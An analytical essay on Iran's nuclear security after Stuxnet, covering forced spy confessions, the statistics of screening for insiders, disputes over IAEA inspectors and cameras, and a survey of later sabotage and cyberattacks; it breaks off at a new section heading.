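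After Fashi's execution, Iran's state broadcaster showed what it said was his Israeli passport. According to the Atlantic Council's *The ‘Tehran’ series isn’t far-fetched*, the journalist Fereshte Ghazi traced the picture to a sample passport on Wikipedia. Someone had inserted Fashi's photograph and left the sample's personal details unchanged. The fake makes the rest of the official evidence against him harder to believe, though it does not prove that he was innocent.

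Mazyar Ebrahimi's case is much clearer. He ran a film and television production company in Iraqi Kurdistan and sold equipment to Iran's state broadcaster. Intelligence Ministry officers arrested him in Tehran on 12 June 2012. On 6 August he and 11 others appeared in a 39-minute television film called "Terror Club", in which they confessed to killing the scientists after weeks of training in Israel. Amnesty International's *Iran TV “Confessions” Breach Suspects’ Rights* (2012) points out that the film showed no evidence for these claims. The film also included Fashi, who had died nearly three months earlier.

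At least one claim in Ebrahimi's confession could be checked. He said he had led the team that killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a deputy director of the Natanz plant. Ebrahimi's brother gave Human Rights Watch receipts that he said proved Ebrahimi had been in Iraqi Kurdistan at the time.

After his release, Ebrahimi told the BBC that interrogators had beaten the soles of his feet with a thick electric cable and broken his foot, according to a summary of the interview in The Algemeiner's *Former Iranian Prisoner* (2019). He told IranWire, an exile news site, that he could not walk on the day his confession was filmed, so two men carried him to a chair in front of the camera, where he repeated what he was told to say. Nader Nouri Kohan, another prisoner in the case, told the IranWire journalist Shahed Alavi (2019), in *Exclusive Interview*, that interrogators had tortured him for five months to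 make him play a senior Mossad officer who had organised the killings.

In March 2013 Tehran's prosecutor announced indictments against 18 people. The trial never took place, and by August 2014 the authorities had quietly released all of them. Ebrahimi had spent 26 months in detention, 16 of them in solitary confinement. The Algemeiner says a power struggle between two intelligence agencies made his release possible. This rivalry, which also left gaps in Fakhrizadeh's protection, apparently led one agency to expose the other's mistake.

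The Iranian government has partly accepted his story. In August 2019 its spokesman, Ali Rabiei, said that some of the confessions were true but others had not gone through an expert counter-espionage process. He called the handling of those cases "unprofessional" and said the victims had received compensation, according to Iran International's *Iran's government confirms torture and forced confession claims*. Rabiei stressed that it had all happened under the previous president, which gave him a political reason to admit it, but Iranian officials rarely concede that a celebrated spy case went wrong.

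Iran kept accusing new people of helping to kill the same scientists. It sentenced Ahmadreza Djalali, an Iranian-Swedish academic arrested in 2016, to death for passing on information that led to the deaths of Ali-Mohammadi and another scientist, Majid Shahriari. Israel National News reports that his lawyers said interrogators had obtained the evidence under duress. Djalali's conviction does not contradict Fashi's, since an informant and a bomber could both have taken part in one killing. But by then the state had also broadcast the false confessions of Ebrahimi's group, which made its claims about who was responsible much less credible.

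Another disputed confession concerned Fakhrizadeh's assassination. In January 2023 state media published a video in which Alireza Akbari, a British-Iranian former deputy defence minister, said he had played a role in the killing. A day earlier BBC Persian had broadcast a recording in which Akbari said interrogators had tortured him for months to make him confess to crimes he had not committed (Reuters, via Malay Mail, 2023). Iran hanged Akbari within days of the video's release.

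### Three suspects from inside the programme

Ebrahimi and Fashi had no known access to a nuclear plant. Three other suspects reportedly did have access to nuclear sites or secrets.

Shahram Amiri, a nuclear researcher, disappeared in 2009 and appeared a year later in contradictory online videos filmed in the United States. He then went to Iran's interests section at the Pakistani embassy in Washington and asked to go home. Amiri said Saudi and American spies had kidnapped him. According to Firstpost, American officials said he was to receive millions of dollars for helping them understand Iran's nuclear programme. He landed in Tehran in July 2010 to a public welcome, but the authorities later detained him.

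Iran Human Rights' *Iranian Authorities Execute Nuclear Scientist* (2016) gives 3 August 2016 as the reported date of Amiri's execution and quotes his mother as saying the judicial process was unfair. In Fortune's *Iran Executes Nuclear Scientist for Spying for U.S* (2016), a judiciary spokesman says Amiri gave the enemy vital information. In his case, evidence from outside Iran supports the charge that he helped the United States, though American officials also had an interest in denying that they had kidnapped him.

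The second suspect is Reza Karimi, whom state television named six days after the explosion at Natanz on 11 April 2021. RFE/RL reports that the broadcast identified him as a 43-year-old from nearby Kashan but did not explain how he could have got into one of the country's most secure sites. Iran said he had fled abroad before the attack. Television also showed what looked like an Interpol notice for his arrest, but Iran International's *Iran Names Natanz ‘Saboteur,’ Says Interpol Notified* casts doubt on it, based on a search of Interpol's website. Iran either identified the saboteur too late to stop him or named the wrong man, in which case the real saboteur may have stayed in his job.

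On 6 August 2025, Iran hanged Roozbeh Vadi, who had a doctorate in nuclear engineering and worked at a research institute of the Atomic Energy Organization. According to The National's *Iran executes man convicted of spying for Israel* (2025), a court found that he had met Mossad officers in Vienna, accepted payment in cryptocurrency, and passed on information about a nuclear scientist whom Israel killed in the war that June. The New Arab's *Man executed by Iran for spying for Israel was nuclear scientist* (2025) describes a video confession in which he also said he had given Mossad information about the main nuclear sites that Israel and the United States later bombed.

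His story is possible, but its timing weakens the link to the killing. Iran Human Rights' *Rouzbeh Vadi and Mehdi Asgharzadeh Executed for Espionage and “ISIS Collaboration”* (2025) says that Iran arrested Vadi 18 months before his execution, or about 16 months before the war. Anything he told Mossad about the scientist was at least that old when Israel struck. It could still have helped Israel identify a target, but Israel would have needed a more recent source to locate him. Israel also didn't need a spy to learn that some scientists mattered. NIAC's *Executions of Rouzbeh Vadi and Mehdi Asgharzadeh* notes that Vadi reportedly published a paper in 2011 with two scientists who died in the war, and anyone could have read their names on it.

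Hengaw's *Iran executes nuclear expert Dr. Roozbeh Vadi for alleged collaboration with Mossad* (2025), a report by a Kurdish human rights group, says the prison executed Vadi in secret and denied him a final family visit. He was on a list of 67 protesters, prisoners of conscience and others facing execution that Iran Human Rights had publicised the day before. Iran Human Rights' director said courts had based these sentences on confessions obtained under torture, and warned that the authorities were using wartime conditions to execute political prisoners with fewer political consequences. Both groups campaign against the government, but the government's spokesman had already admitted that the security services sometimes got confessions badly wrong.

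None of these three was accused of bringing Stuxnet into Natanz. In 2019 Zetter and another journalist, Huib Modderkolk, reported that Dutch intelligence had recruited an agent who helped get the worm into the plant. Their account relies on unnamed intelligence sources, and the infected contractors may also have played a part. Iran is not known to have caught the agent they describe.

### Why most suspects would be innocent

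Spies are rare, and this makes them hard to find by screening a whole workforce. Suppose that a nuclear organisation has 5,000 staff, five of whom are agents. Its security department has a good screening method, perhaps a mixture of interviews and checks on money and foreign contacts, which catches 80 per cent of agents and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of innocent people. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

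| | Agents | Innocent staff |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 4,995 |
| Flagged | 4 | About 100 |
| Cleared | 1 | About 4,895 |

Only about one in 26 of the people flagged is an agent. The fifth agent has passed the screen and may now attract less suspicion. If the department repeats the screen every year and its errors fall on different people each time, after ten years it will have flagged more than 900 innocent employees.

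The same result can be expressed as odds. Before the screen, the odds that a given employee is an agent are 1 to 999. The screen flags 80 per cent of agents and 2 per cent of innocent people, so for someone who has been flagged the odds are 40 times higher, at 40 to 999, or about 1 to 25. A second check of the same quality, based on quite different evidence, would multiply the odds by 40 again and leave about three agents and two innocent people under suspicion. This is a much better basis for an arrest, although the two checks together would have missed two agents.

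Investigators can do better still by starting from a particular leak. If only 20 people could have seen a stolen document and one of them leaked it, each has a 1 in 20 chance of being the leaker before any screening. A single positive result from the original screen would then make that person more likely than not to be the leaker. Salehi's restrictions on access could therefore help to find spies as well as limit what they learn, if the agency keeps reliable records of who saw what.

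### What a forced confession is worth

A confession helps to identify a spy only if guilty people are more likely to confess than innocent ones. Suppose interrogators torture everyone the screen has flagged, and nine out of ten confess whether or not they are guilty. About 90 innocent people and three or four agents would confess. The odds that any one of them is an agent would still be about 1 to 25, the same as before the torture. But the security service would now have more than 90 confessions, each of which looks like proof to a judge or a television audience.

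A scripted confession harms an investigation. It contains only what the investigators already believe, so it can't reveal a method they haven't thought of, and once they have announced a culprit, they have a strong reason to stop looking for another. If Ebrahimi's group was innocent, as the evidence strongly suggests, the people who killed the scientists had more than two years to cover their tracks or strike again while the ministry's main suspects were in prison.

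False accusations also spread through people's acquaintances. IranWire reports that, apart from Ebrahimi and some of his relatives, almost all the detainees in his case knew or had worked with one woman, Maryam Zargar. When a security service acts on weak tips, people can also use it to get rid of their rivals. Ebrahimi blames his arrest on corruption at the state broadcaster and on a competing contractor.

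Investigators could test a confession by looking for details that they did not supply and that someone else can confirm, such as the location of a hidden radio or a payment that a bank can trace. Iran may have such evidence against some of the people it has executed. Secrecy about sources is normal in spy cases, since a public trial might reveal how Iran found an agent, but a court can examine secret evidence without letting interrogators dictate what the defendant says.

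### What suspicion does to a workforce

Fear of being accused is likely to discourage engineers from reporting faults, although no public study has measured this in Iran's nuclear programme. If an engineer at Natanz notices that centrifuges in one cascade are breaking unusually often, reporting it might expose sabotage early, but it might also lead investigators to ask who installed the machines, who last updated the controller and why the engineer noticed only now. Replacing the broken machines without comment is safer for the engineer, but this silence makes the plant an easier target for another Stuxnet.

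Unwitting insiders have a similar problem. A contractor who finds malware on a laptop after visiting the plant can give valuable warning, but he has little reason to come forward if the Intelligence Ministry may treat him as the person who planted it.

Restricting access can also make sabotage harder to notice. An engineer who sees only one part of the process can reveal less to a foreign intelligence service, but is also less likely to notice that the valve pressures don't match the readings on someone else's screen. The restrictions may still be worthwhile, but someone trustworthy must be able to see the whole plant, and that person becomes the most valuable recruit for an enemy.

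Recruitment suffers too, because a talented physicist choosing between a nuclear laboratory and a job abroad has to consider the danger of assassination by Israel and arrest by Iran. Salehi's promises of better pay and conditions suggest that he knew he needed to keep such people.

### Does punishment deter?

The argument for harsh, visible punishment is that it deters people whom investigators would never find. An employee who might have accepted money from Mossad may refuse after seeing a colleague hanged. Such refusals leave no trace, so a list of the spies who were not deterred is not enough to show that the policy has failed.

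There is some evidence that exposure also deters the foreign services. In 2012, senior Israeli security officials told Time that Mossad had cut its operations in Iran by "dozens of percent", including efforts to recruit spies inside the nuclear programme. According to Israel National News, one official attributed this to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's worry about what would happen if an operation was discovered or went wrong. The article links the caution to Fashi's capture, but also mentions the risk of Iranian retaliation abroad. The reduction did not last, since Israel carried out some of its boldest operations in Iran in the following years.

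Iran's strongest success was against the CIA. The United States Institute of Peace reports that Iranian investigators discovered a messaging platform that the agency used to communicate with informants. According to the New York Times, a senior CIA officer warned in a 2021 cable that Iran had devastated the American network and left few sources. The CIA had no reason to invent such a failure. Investigators found the platform by technical means, and it could lead them to people who had actually been in contact with the agency, without anyone having to confess.

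Deterrence depends on this kind of accuracy, because the threat of punishment discourages employees from spying only if spying is more dangerous than staying loyal. That difference in danger is large if the security services mostly catch real agents, but it shrinks if they also imprison and torture innocent people like Ebrahimi, since loyalty then offers less protection. This can happen even as the punishments become more frightening.

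Harsh punishment can also trap people who would like to stop spying. Someone who has met a foreign officer once and accepted a small payment could help Iranian counter-intelligence a great deal by describing how he was approached and perhaps by feeding the officer false information. But he will come forward only if he expects to survive. Amiri returned to Iran voluntarily, and Iran hanged him six years later. Other employees who have become involved with a foreign service have good reason to think it is safer to keep working for it or to leave the country for good.

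## Why did Iran come to treat inspectors and their cameras as a threat?

Iran can limit what its own engineers see and arrest those it distrusts, but by treaty it must let foreigners into its nuclear plants. IAEA inspectors walk through the halls, count the machines and leave cameras running. Iranian officials have complained since at least 2012 that this access helps saboteurs. Critics suspect that Iran uses the complaint to hide work or win concessions.

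### What inspectors record and who can read it

The IAEA checks nuclear material through inspections, seals, cameras and accounting, which are together called safeguards. Iran's safeguards agreement dates from 1974. In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. It also accepted checks on more than nuclear material, including on the workshops that make centrifuge parts. The United States left the deal in 2018.

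At an enrichment plant, inspectors count the cascades, note which ones are receiving gas, and take samples that reveal how far Iran has enriched its uranium. Samples from 22 April 2021 showed enrichment of up to 63 per cent, when Iran was enriching to a nominal 60, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (7 September 2021). A seal on a machine shows whether anyone has used it since the last visit, and a camera records what happens between visits. Inspectors call this unbroken record "continuity of knowledge". If the record has a gap, inspectors who can still see what is in a room can't tell what someone has taken out of it.

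Some of this equipment regularly sends data to the agency's headquarters in Vienna. The rest stores data on site, and inspectors must service it at least every three months. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief shows off Iran style nuke monitoring camera* describes a camera of the kind used in Iran, which Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, showed to reporters. It has its own batteries and data storage and no network connection. The agency uses 1,000 to 2,000 of these cameras worldwide.

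The inspectors' findings reach many more people than the footage does. The agency reports to its member states every quarter, and journalists often see the reports the same day. The agency's board made the September 2021 report public after eight days. It lists how many cascades of each centrifuge type were in the main plant at Natanz and how many were receiving gas. Albright and colleagues used earlier counts like these to estimate the damage from Stuxnet, and the worm's makers could have done the same.

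### The power lines at Fordow

Fereydoun Abbasi, then head of Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, told the International Atomic Energy Agency's annual conference in September 2012 that "terrorists and saboteurs might have intruded the Agency." In the speech, *Statement of H.E Dr. Fereydoun Abbasi* (2012), he said that explosives had cut the power lines from the city of Qom to the Fordow enrichment plant on 17 August, and that an inspector had asked early the next morning to make an unannounced visit. He pointed out that a power cut can break centrifuges, and asked who except an inspector could get in so quickly to record the damage.

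The agency had no immediate response, according to IOL's *Iran says saboteurs targeted power lines*. Abbasi did not name the inspector or offer evidence that this person knew about the explosion. Unannounced inspections are supposed to come at unpredictable times, so some will follow an incident by chance. If inspectors asked for two a month (an invented figure), the chance of a request on any particular morning would be about one in 15.

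His other, better argument was that the agency had kept publishing exact figures for centrifuges and enriched uranium even after Stuxnet and the sabotage of vacuum equipment, which let the attackers see how well they had done. In May 2012 he had shown the director general and two deputies a device with explosives inside and asked them to stop publishing such details. He complained that the latest report was even more precise.

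This objection does not depend on any inspector being a spy. The agency could publish less or publish later, but other governments would then know less about a programme they already distrusted. Abbasi also weakened his own case slightly by saying that the published reports had shown the plotters that they had failed.

### An alarm at the gate

On 28 October 2019, guards at Natanz stopped an inspector after a detector for nitrates, which some explosives contain, sounded an alarm. Iran's representative in Vienna said the guards repeated the test several times and that only she set it off. While they waited for a woman to search her, she went to the bathroom, and afterwards she no longer tested positive. The Associated Press reported that Iranian staff took samples from the bathroom and seized her handbag.

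Iran cancelled the inspector's accreditation, apparently the first time it had done so, according to BBC's *Iran cancels accreditation of IAEA nuclear inspector* (2019). The IAEA disagreed with Iran's account but gave no details. It also objected that Iran had briefly stopped her from leaving the country, which the agency's acting head called "not acceptable", according to Space Daily's *Iran's treatment of nuclear inspector not acceptable*.

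Such an alarm is a good reason to search someone but poor evidence of sabotage, because nitrates are common in fertilizer and traces can get onto skin or a bag innocently. The laboratory results from the handbag and the bathroom would have been much more informative, but neither side is known to have published any.

### Sealed recordings

In January 2021 Iran told the agency that a new law required it to stop inspections that went beyond its safeguards agreement. The change took effect on 23 February. Inspectors kept regular access to the enrichment plants but could no longer enter daily on request. They also lost access to recordings from the cameras that monitored centrifuges in storage.

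Two days before the deadline, Grossi and Ali Akbar Salehi, who was by then back in charge of the nuclear programme, agreed on a stopgap. The agency's equipment would keep recording for three months, and the data would stay in Iran under seal. Iran would hand it over if the parties restored the 2015 deal (Masterson, 2022, *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*). In May the two sides extended the arrangement by a month. It lapsed on 24 June, although informal indications from Iran suggested that the equipment was still running.

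The stopgap addressed Iran's fear of leaks, because recent footage could not leave the country. It also gave Iran something to trade, since the agency would need that footage to reconstruct what had happened during the missing months.

Iran tightened security at the plants at about the same time. After the explosion at Natanz on 11 April 2021, it temporarily kept inspectors out of the area between the cascades. IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) reports that since that month guards had subjected inspectors to "excessively invasive" physical searches, which left them feeling intimidated. The searches continued into the autumn despite the agency's protests. Their timing suggests that the guards were alarmed, although intimidating inspectors would also have suited anyone who wanted to keep them away.

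### The attack on Karaj

The TESA complex at Karaj, west of Tehran, had a workshop that made centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows, the flexible joints in a rotor. Four IAEA cameras monitored the workshop. On 23 June 2021 an attack, which Iran blames on Israel, damaged the site, and Iran took the cameras down. The agency asked on 9 July and again on 12 August to check them.

On 4 September Iran finally showed the cameras to inspectors at the Atomic Energy Organization. One was destroyed, one was badly damaged, and two looked intact. The inspectors recovered the storage media from three cameras and sealed the media without examining the contents. The destroyed camera's storage medium and recording unit were missing from the remains.

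Eight days later Grossi reached an agreement in Tehran that allowed inspectors to service their equipment. The new storage media would stay in Iran under two seals, one from each side, so neither could open them without the other finding out. Iran let inspectors do this work at every site except the Karaj workshop, where it turned them away on 26 September. In the IAEA's report of that date, Grossi called this a breach of the agreement. Iran said the agreement had never covered Karaj, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Failure to Cooperate with the IAEA is Raising Tensions*.

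In a letter of 28 October, Iran gave another reason, saying it was investigating whether "terrorists" had used the agency's cameras to launch the attack, and asked the agency to help. The agency's September accounts of its correspondence over Karaj do not mention this suspicion. AFP's *IAEA denies its cameras had role in Iran nuclear site attack* (2021) reports that Grossi "categorically" rejected the idea in November. He later called it "simply absurd" in an interview quoted in Ynet's *UN watchdog says Iran will allow new cameras at nuclear site*.

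### Could the cameras have helped the attackers?

An attacker might have hacked the cameras, obtained their pictures from someone at the agency, or hidden something inside them before they reached Karaj.

The cameras had no network connection, so remote hacking looks unlikely. Iranian officials still had reason for some concern, because the controllers at Natanz had no internet connection either. People with legitimate work there brought Stuxnet in, and inspectors also have to handle the cameras to service them. But even a corrupted camera would have needed some way to send its pictures out.

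Only footage recorded up to 23 February could have leaked, because later footage was still under seal in Iran when the attack took place. The older footage could have shown an attacker the layout of the workshop, but not any recent changes.

Hidden hardware is the easiest possibility to test. If Abbasi and Zarif were telling the truth, Iran had already found explosives in equipment it had bought. Iran had all four cameras from June, two of them apparently intact, so its engineers could have opened one and looked for a transmitter or an altered part. But Iran has published no such finding, and Ynet notes that Iran offered no evidence for the allegation.

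Grossi, too, overstated his case. He said the cameras "cannot be tampered with", but he showed reporters only that physical tampering would leave a trace. A trace helps only if someone looks for it, so Iran's request to examine the equipment was reasonable, even though its accusation was weak.

### What the record lost

The agency had no cameras in the workshop for about six months. Iran resumed work there in August and had made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges by mid-November, according to Wall Street Journal reports that Masterson cites. Iran restarted production while the investigation was supposedly preventing it from accepting new cameras.

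These parts matter because every centrifuge needs a rotor. If inspectors know how many rotors Iran has made, they can subtract those that are installed, stored or scrapped. Any that remain could be in a secret plant. Without a reliable total, inspectors can't tell whether any rotors are unaccounted for.

On 1 December the agency confirmed that Iran was enriching uranium in 166 advanced centrifuges at Fordow. Asked whether they had come from Karaj, Grossi said "it would be a logical conclusion". If he was right, and the newspaper's figure was complete, most of the rotors from those months ended up at Fordow, where inspectors could count them. But the cameras were gone, so nobody could check the newspaper's figure.

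The missing storage medium would have held pictures from before the attack and perhaps of the attack itself. An official at the Atomic Energy Organization insisted that the attack had destroyed it, according to Press TV's *Iran official says IAEA camera memory destroyed in June attack* (2021). Grossi doubted that it could have vanished. An explosion can destroy a memory card, but investigators would normally hope to find fragments of the card and the recording unit around it.

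### Why the compromise worked for a while

On 15 December 2021 the two sides settled the dispute. According to the IAEA's report of that day, the agency would lend Iran a sample camera and its technical information, and Iranian security and judicial officials would analyse the camera on 19 December with inspectors present. The agency would then install new cameras at Karaj before the end of the month. Masterson cites a report that it did so on schedule.

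The arrangement answered Iran's technical question without requiring the agency to accept the accusation. Iranian officials could not alter the sample unnoticed because inspectors were present, and the agency did not have to hand over cameras already in use. Iran gave up little secrecy because the new recordings would remain in the country. AFP's *Iran says UN can't see nuclear images until sanctions end* (2021) reports that an Iranian official said the next day that the recordings would stay in Iran.

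Iran could also present the outcome as a victory. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's Atomic Energy Organization, said there was no new agreement and that Iran had simply given permission after the IAEA met three conditions: an investigation of the sabotage, the IAEA's condemnation of it, and an inspection of the cameras, according to Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021). Pressure from the United States also helped, as it had threatened to call a special meeting of the IAEA's board to censure Iran if the dispute lasted beyond the end of the year.

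Examining a sample camera can show that the design contains no transmitter, but not that every camera matches the design. To check that, Iran would have needed to compare the sample with the cameras it had removed, or choose the sample at random from the batch that the agency was about to install. The published terms include neither step.

Within a month Iran told the IAEA it would make the parts at Isfahan instead (JNS, *IAEA*, 2022). The agency installed cameras there but could not confirm whether production had begun, because it had no access to the recordings (IAEA, 2022). In April Iran moved the Karaj machines to Natanz. It asked the agency to install cameras there too, and the agency removed its seals from the machines only after installing them (IAEA, 2022). Iran's acting ambassador said the agency would not get access to the recordings until the 2015 nuclear deal was back in force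 (Tasnim, *JCPOA Revival Precondition for IAEA Access to Surveillance Camera Data*).

The arrangement ended in June 2022. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) quotes a letter in which Iran announced the removal of agency cameras, an enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy water plant, saying they went beyond its safeguards agreement. At the time, the agency had 27 cameras in Iran under the 2015 deal. The quoted passage does not mention sabotage or tampering. Grossi warned that if the interruption lasted more than three to four weeks, the agency would need much stricter checks to confirm what Iran had made.

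### After the bombing

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's 35-nation board found Iran in breach of its obligations, and Israel attacked the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026). Later that month, under a new law, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency. It cited the agency's failure to condemn the Israeli and American attacks, as well as safety concerns, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

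According to IRNA (2025), Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, complained that the agency regularly spoke up about a threatened Ukrainian power plant but "remained silent" about Iran. This was not literally true, since the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records that Grossi reported the operation to the board and the Security Council on the day it began. Eslami's underlying grievance was that Iran had accepted heavy monitoring and its enemies had bombed the monitored plants anyway.

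In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* reports that by 12 November Iran had announced that the agreement was void, without formally notifying the agency, and had taken no steps to carry it out. A second war began in February 2026.

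The IAEA board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China opposed the decision and can veto any measure.

On the day of the vote, Iran's ambassador, Najafi, argued in *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement* (2026) that Iran was unable rather than unwilling to give access. He pointed out that the agency had withdrawn its own inspectors for safety reasons, and cited treaty rules that excuse a state when compliance becomes impossible or circumstances change fundamentally. The agency maintains that Iran cannot suspend safeguards "under any circumstances", according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026).

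By November 2026 the UN nuclear agency had inspected only one Iranian facility since the June 2025 war, the Bushehr power station, most recently on 12–15 September. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refused even to discuss inspections while the American president was threatening further attacks. The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but it has been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 per cent, enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

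The agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, or whether it holds nuclear material. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Najafi replied that they were blaming the victim (Press TV, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026).

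### Fear or pretext?

Iran has good reason to fear that monitoring helps its enemies. Attackers can learn from published reports how much damage they have done, and a dishonest inspector could tell them more. The risk of bribery became more concrete in 2026, when the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. Iran wrote to the agency about the offer and stressed the need for confidentiality.

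The bombing itself is weaker evidence than it seems. Natanz and Fordow were well known long before 2025, and Israel had other sources, including, by Iran's account, at least one nuclear scientist. The agency says it does not know the exact location of the new Isfahan plant, so it cannot have revealed it.

There is also plenty of evidence that Iran was bargaining. Iranian officials tied the sealed recordings to sanctions relief and a restored deal. In September 2026 President Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification only as part of a diplomatic agreement. Iran thus expects something in return for access that the agency considers a legal duty. This does not necessarily contradict Najafi, since an agreement could end the threat of attack.

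Concealment is harder to establish as a motive. In 2021 the agency reported that nuclear material had been present at three undeclared places in Iran and that it did not know where the material was. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) links the referral to Iran's failure to cooperate with the agency's investigation of that material. Iran therefore had a reason to avoid inspectors' questions that was unrelated to sabotage. Najafi replied that the agency has never reported the diversion of "one gram", but this is weaker evidence for the period since June 2025 because inspectors could not check.

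These motives can coexist. A security officer may sincerely distrust the cameras while a negotiator finds it useful to keep them out. The attack at Karaj was real, and a technical inspection was a fair request. But Iran made its specific charge against the cameras late and without evidence, and it still withheld the recordings after its experts had examined the sample camera. Bargaining explains that last decision better than fear of the cameras does.

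Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the motives.

| Evidence | Would support real fear | Would support a pretext |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's laboratory findings on the Karaj cameras | An altered part that is missing from the agency's sample | No alteration, or no examination before the October letter |
| The sealed recordings from 2021 and 2022 | Little by themselves, though a match with Iran's declared production would weaken the case for concealment | More rotors than Iran declares, or unexplained gaps |
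| Internal Iranian orders | Security officers asked for the restrictions before negotiators did | Negotiators chose the timing |
| Iran's response to monitoring that reveals no locations | It accepts | It refuses, or demands sanctions relief first |

The last of these tests is hard to apply to the uranium stockpile. Iran has refused to provide a written account of it, though doing so would not put any inspector in danger. An account that said where the uranium was could also show the United States and Israel where to bomb, so even a sincere government might hesitate. Stating only the quantities would be much less risky. In November 2026 the agency encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. If Iran refused even the least revealing of these, fear of attack would be unlikely to explain it.

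## Did these measures prevent later sabotage?

Iran's enemies kept attacking its strategic facilities while it replaced foreign equipment, built its national network, hunted for spies and restricted inspectors. No publicly known malware has broken centrifuges since Stuxnet. But saboteurs blew up parts of Natanz twice, and hackers shut down fuel stations across the country twice and apparently started a fire in a steel plant. In 2025, Israel and the United States bombed the nuclear sites.

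The table lists the main incidents since 2010. It leaves out the killings of scientists, the attack on the Karaj workshop, and the disputed claims about a rigged centrifuge platform and the routers at Isfahan. The last column gives the Iranian measure that should have stopped each attack if it had worked as officials described.

| Date | Target | Reported way in | Damage | Strength of the evidence | Measure that should have stopped it |
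|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Government, company and university computers (Flame, a spying program) | Network; first entry unknown | Theft of files and recordings | Strong for the program, anonymous officials for its makers | National network, Iranian antivirus software |
| April 2012 | Oil industry and other businesses (Wiper, a program that erases disks) | Unknown | Erased computers | Strong for the attacks, weak for the makers | National network, Iranian antivirus software |
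| January 2018 | Nuclear archive in Tehran | Physical break-in | Theft of half a ton of records | Strong; Iranian officials admitted it | Search for insiders |
| July 2020 | Centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz | Explosion, probably with help from an insider or supplier | Most of the main hall | Strong for the damage, fair for the method | Search for insiders, checks on suppliers |
| April 2021 | Power supply at Natanz | Explosion inside the site | Power system and an unknown number of centrifuges | Strong for the explosion, disputed for the damage | Search for insiders, checks on suppliers |
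| July 2021 | Railways | Network | Disrupted trains, false messages on station boards | Strong | National network |
| October 2021 | Fuel stations | Network | Payment system down for days | Strong | National network |
| June 2022 | Three steelmakers | Network, perhaps through a supplier | A fire and at least one halted plant | Fair; the companies denied serious damage | Firewall for Siemens systems, Iranian control systems |
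| December 2023 | Fuel stations | Network | About 70 per cent of stations disrupted | Strong; the oil minister confirmed it | National network |
| June 2025 | Bank Sepah and the Nobitex cryptocurrency exchange | Network | Cash machines down, about $90 million lost | Strong for the disruption, hackers' word for the destroyed data | National network |
| June 2025 | Nuclear sites | Air strikes, with cyber operations against air defences | Bombing of the main sites | Strong, though inspectors have not been back to measure the damage | None |
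| 28 February 2026 | Communications, sensors, traffic cameras and a prayer app | Network, with help from human spies | Disrupted communications; intelligence used to kill the Supreme Leader | Official for the disruption, anonymous sources for the cameras | National network, search for insiders |

### Flame and Wiper

In April 2012, a program began erasing computers at Iranian businesses. Firstpost reports that within hours of an attack on the oil ministry, technicians disconnected the ministry, oil rigs and the Khark Island oil terminal from the internet. Kaspersky later examined several erased disks and concluded in *What was that Wiper thing?* that the program probably destroyed its own components first, then documents, and kept erasing until the computer crashed. The company is certain that the attacks happened but has never recovered a copy of the program. Some file names resemble those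 in Stuxnet's family of malware, which suggests a link but doesn't prove one.

While looking for Wiper, Kaspersky found a spying toolkit called Flame. Kaspersky's *The Flame* describes it as about 20 times the size of Stuxnet and able to record conversations through a computer's microphone, take pictures of the screen and copy network traffic. Its operators could also tell it to spread across a local network, even to Windows 7 computers with every security update installed. Nakashima, Miller and Tate's *U.S., Israel developed Flame computer virus to slow Iranian nuclear efforts* explains that one of its tricks was to pose as a routine Microsoft update. In a single week of spring 2012, 3,702 Iranian internet addresses contacted one of the servers that collected the stolen data, according to Computerwoche.

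Western officials told Nakashima and colleagues that the United States and Israel had built Flame together to prepare to sabotage the nuclear programme. They said Israel had then attacked the oil industry on its own, which surprised the Americans and led to Flame's discovery. The officials were anonymous, and any Americans among them had a reason to blame Israel for exposing a joint operation.

Most of Iran's countermeasures had barely begun in 2012, so these attacks are a poor test of them. The attacks show, however, that Iran had become better at diagnosing malware. Its computer emergency team had relied on foreign researchers to understand Stuxnet, but by the end of May 2012 it had published its own description of Flame. A deputy minister said Iranian experts had delivered a removal tool to selected organisations early that month, before Kaspersky announced its discovery of Flame. But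 Flame had been in use since at least early 2010, so Iran had missed it for about two years.

### The warehouse in Tehran

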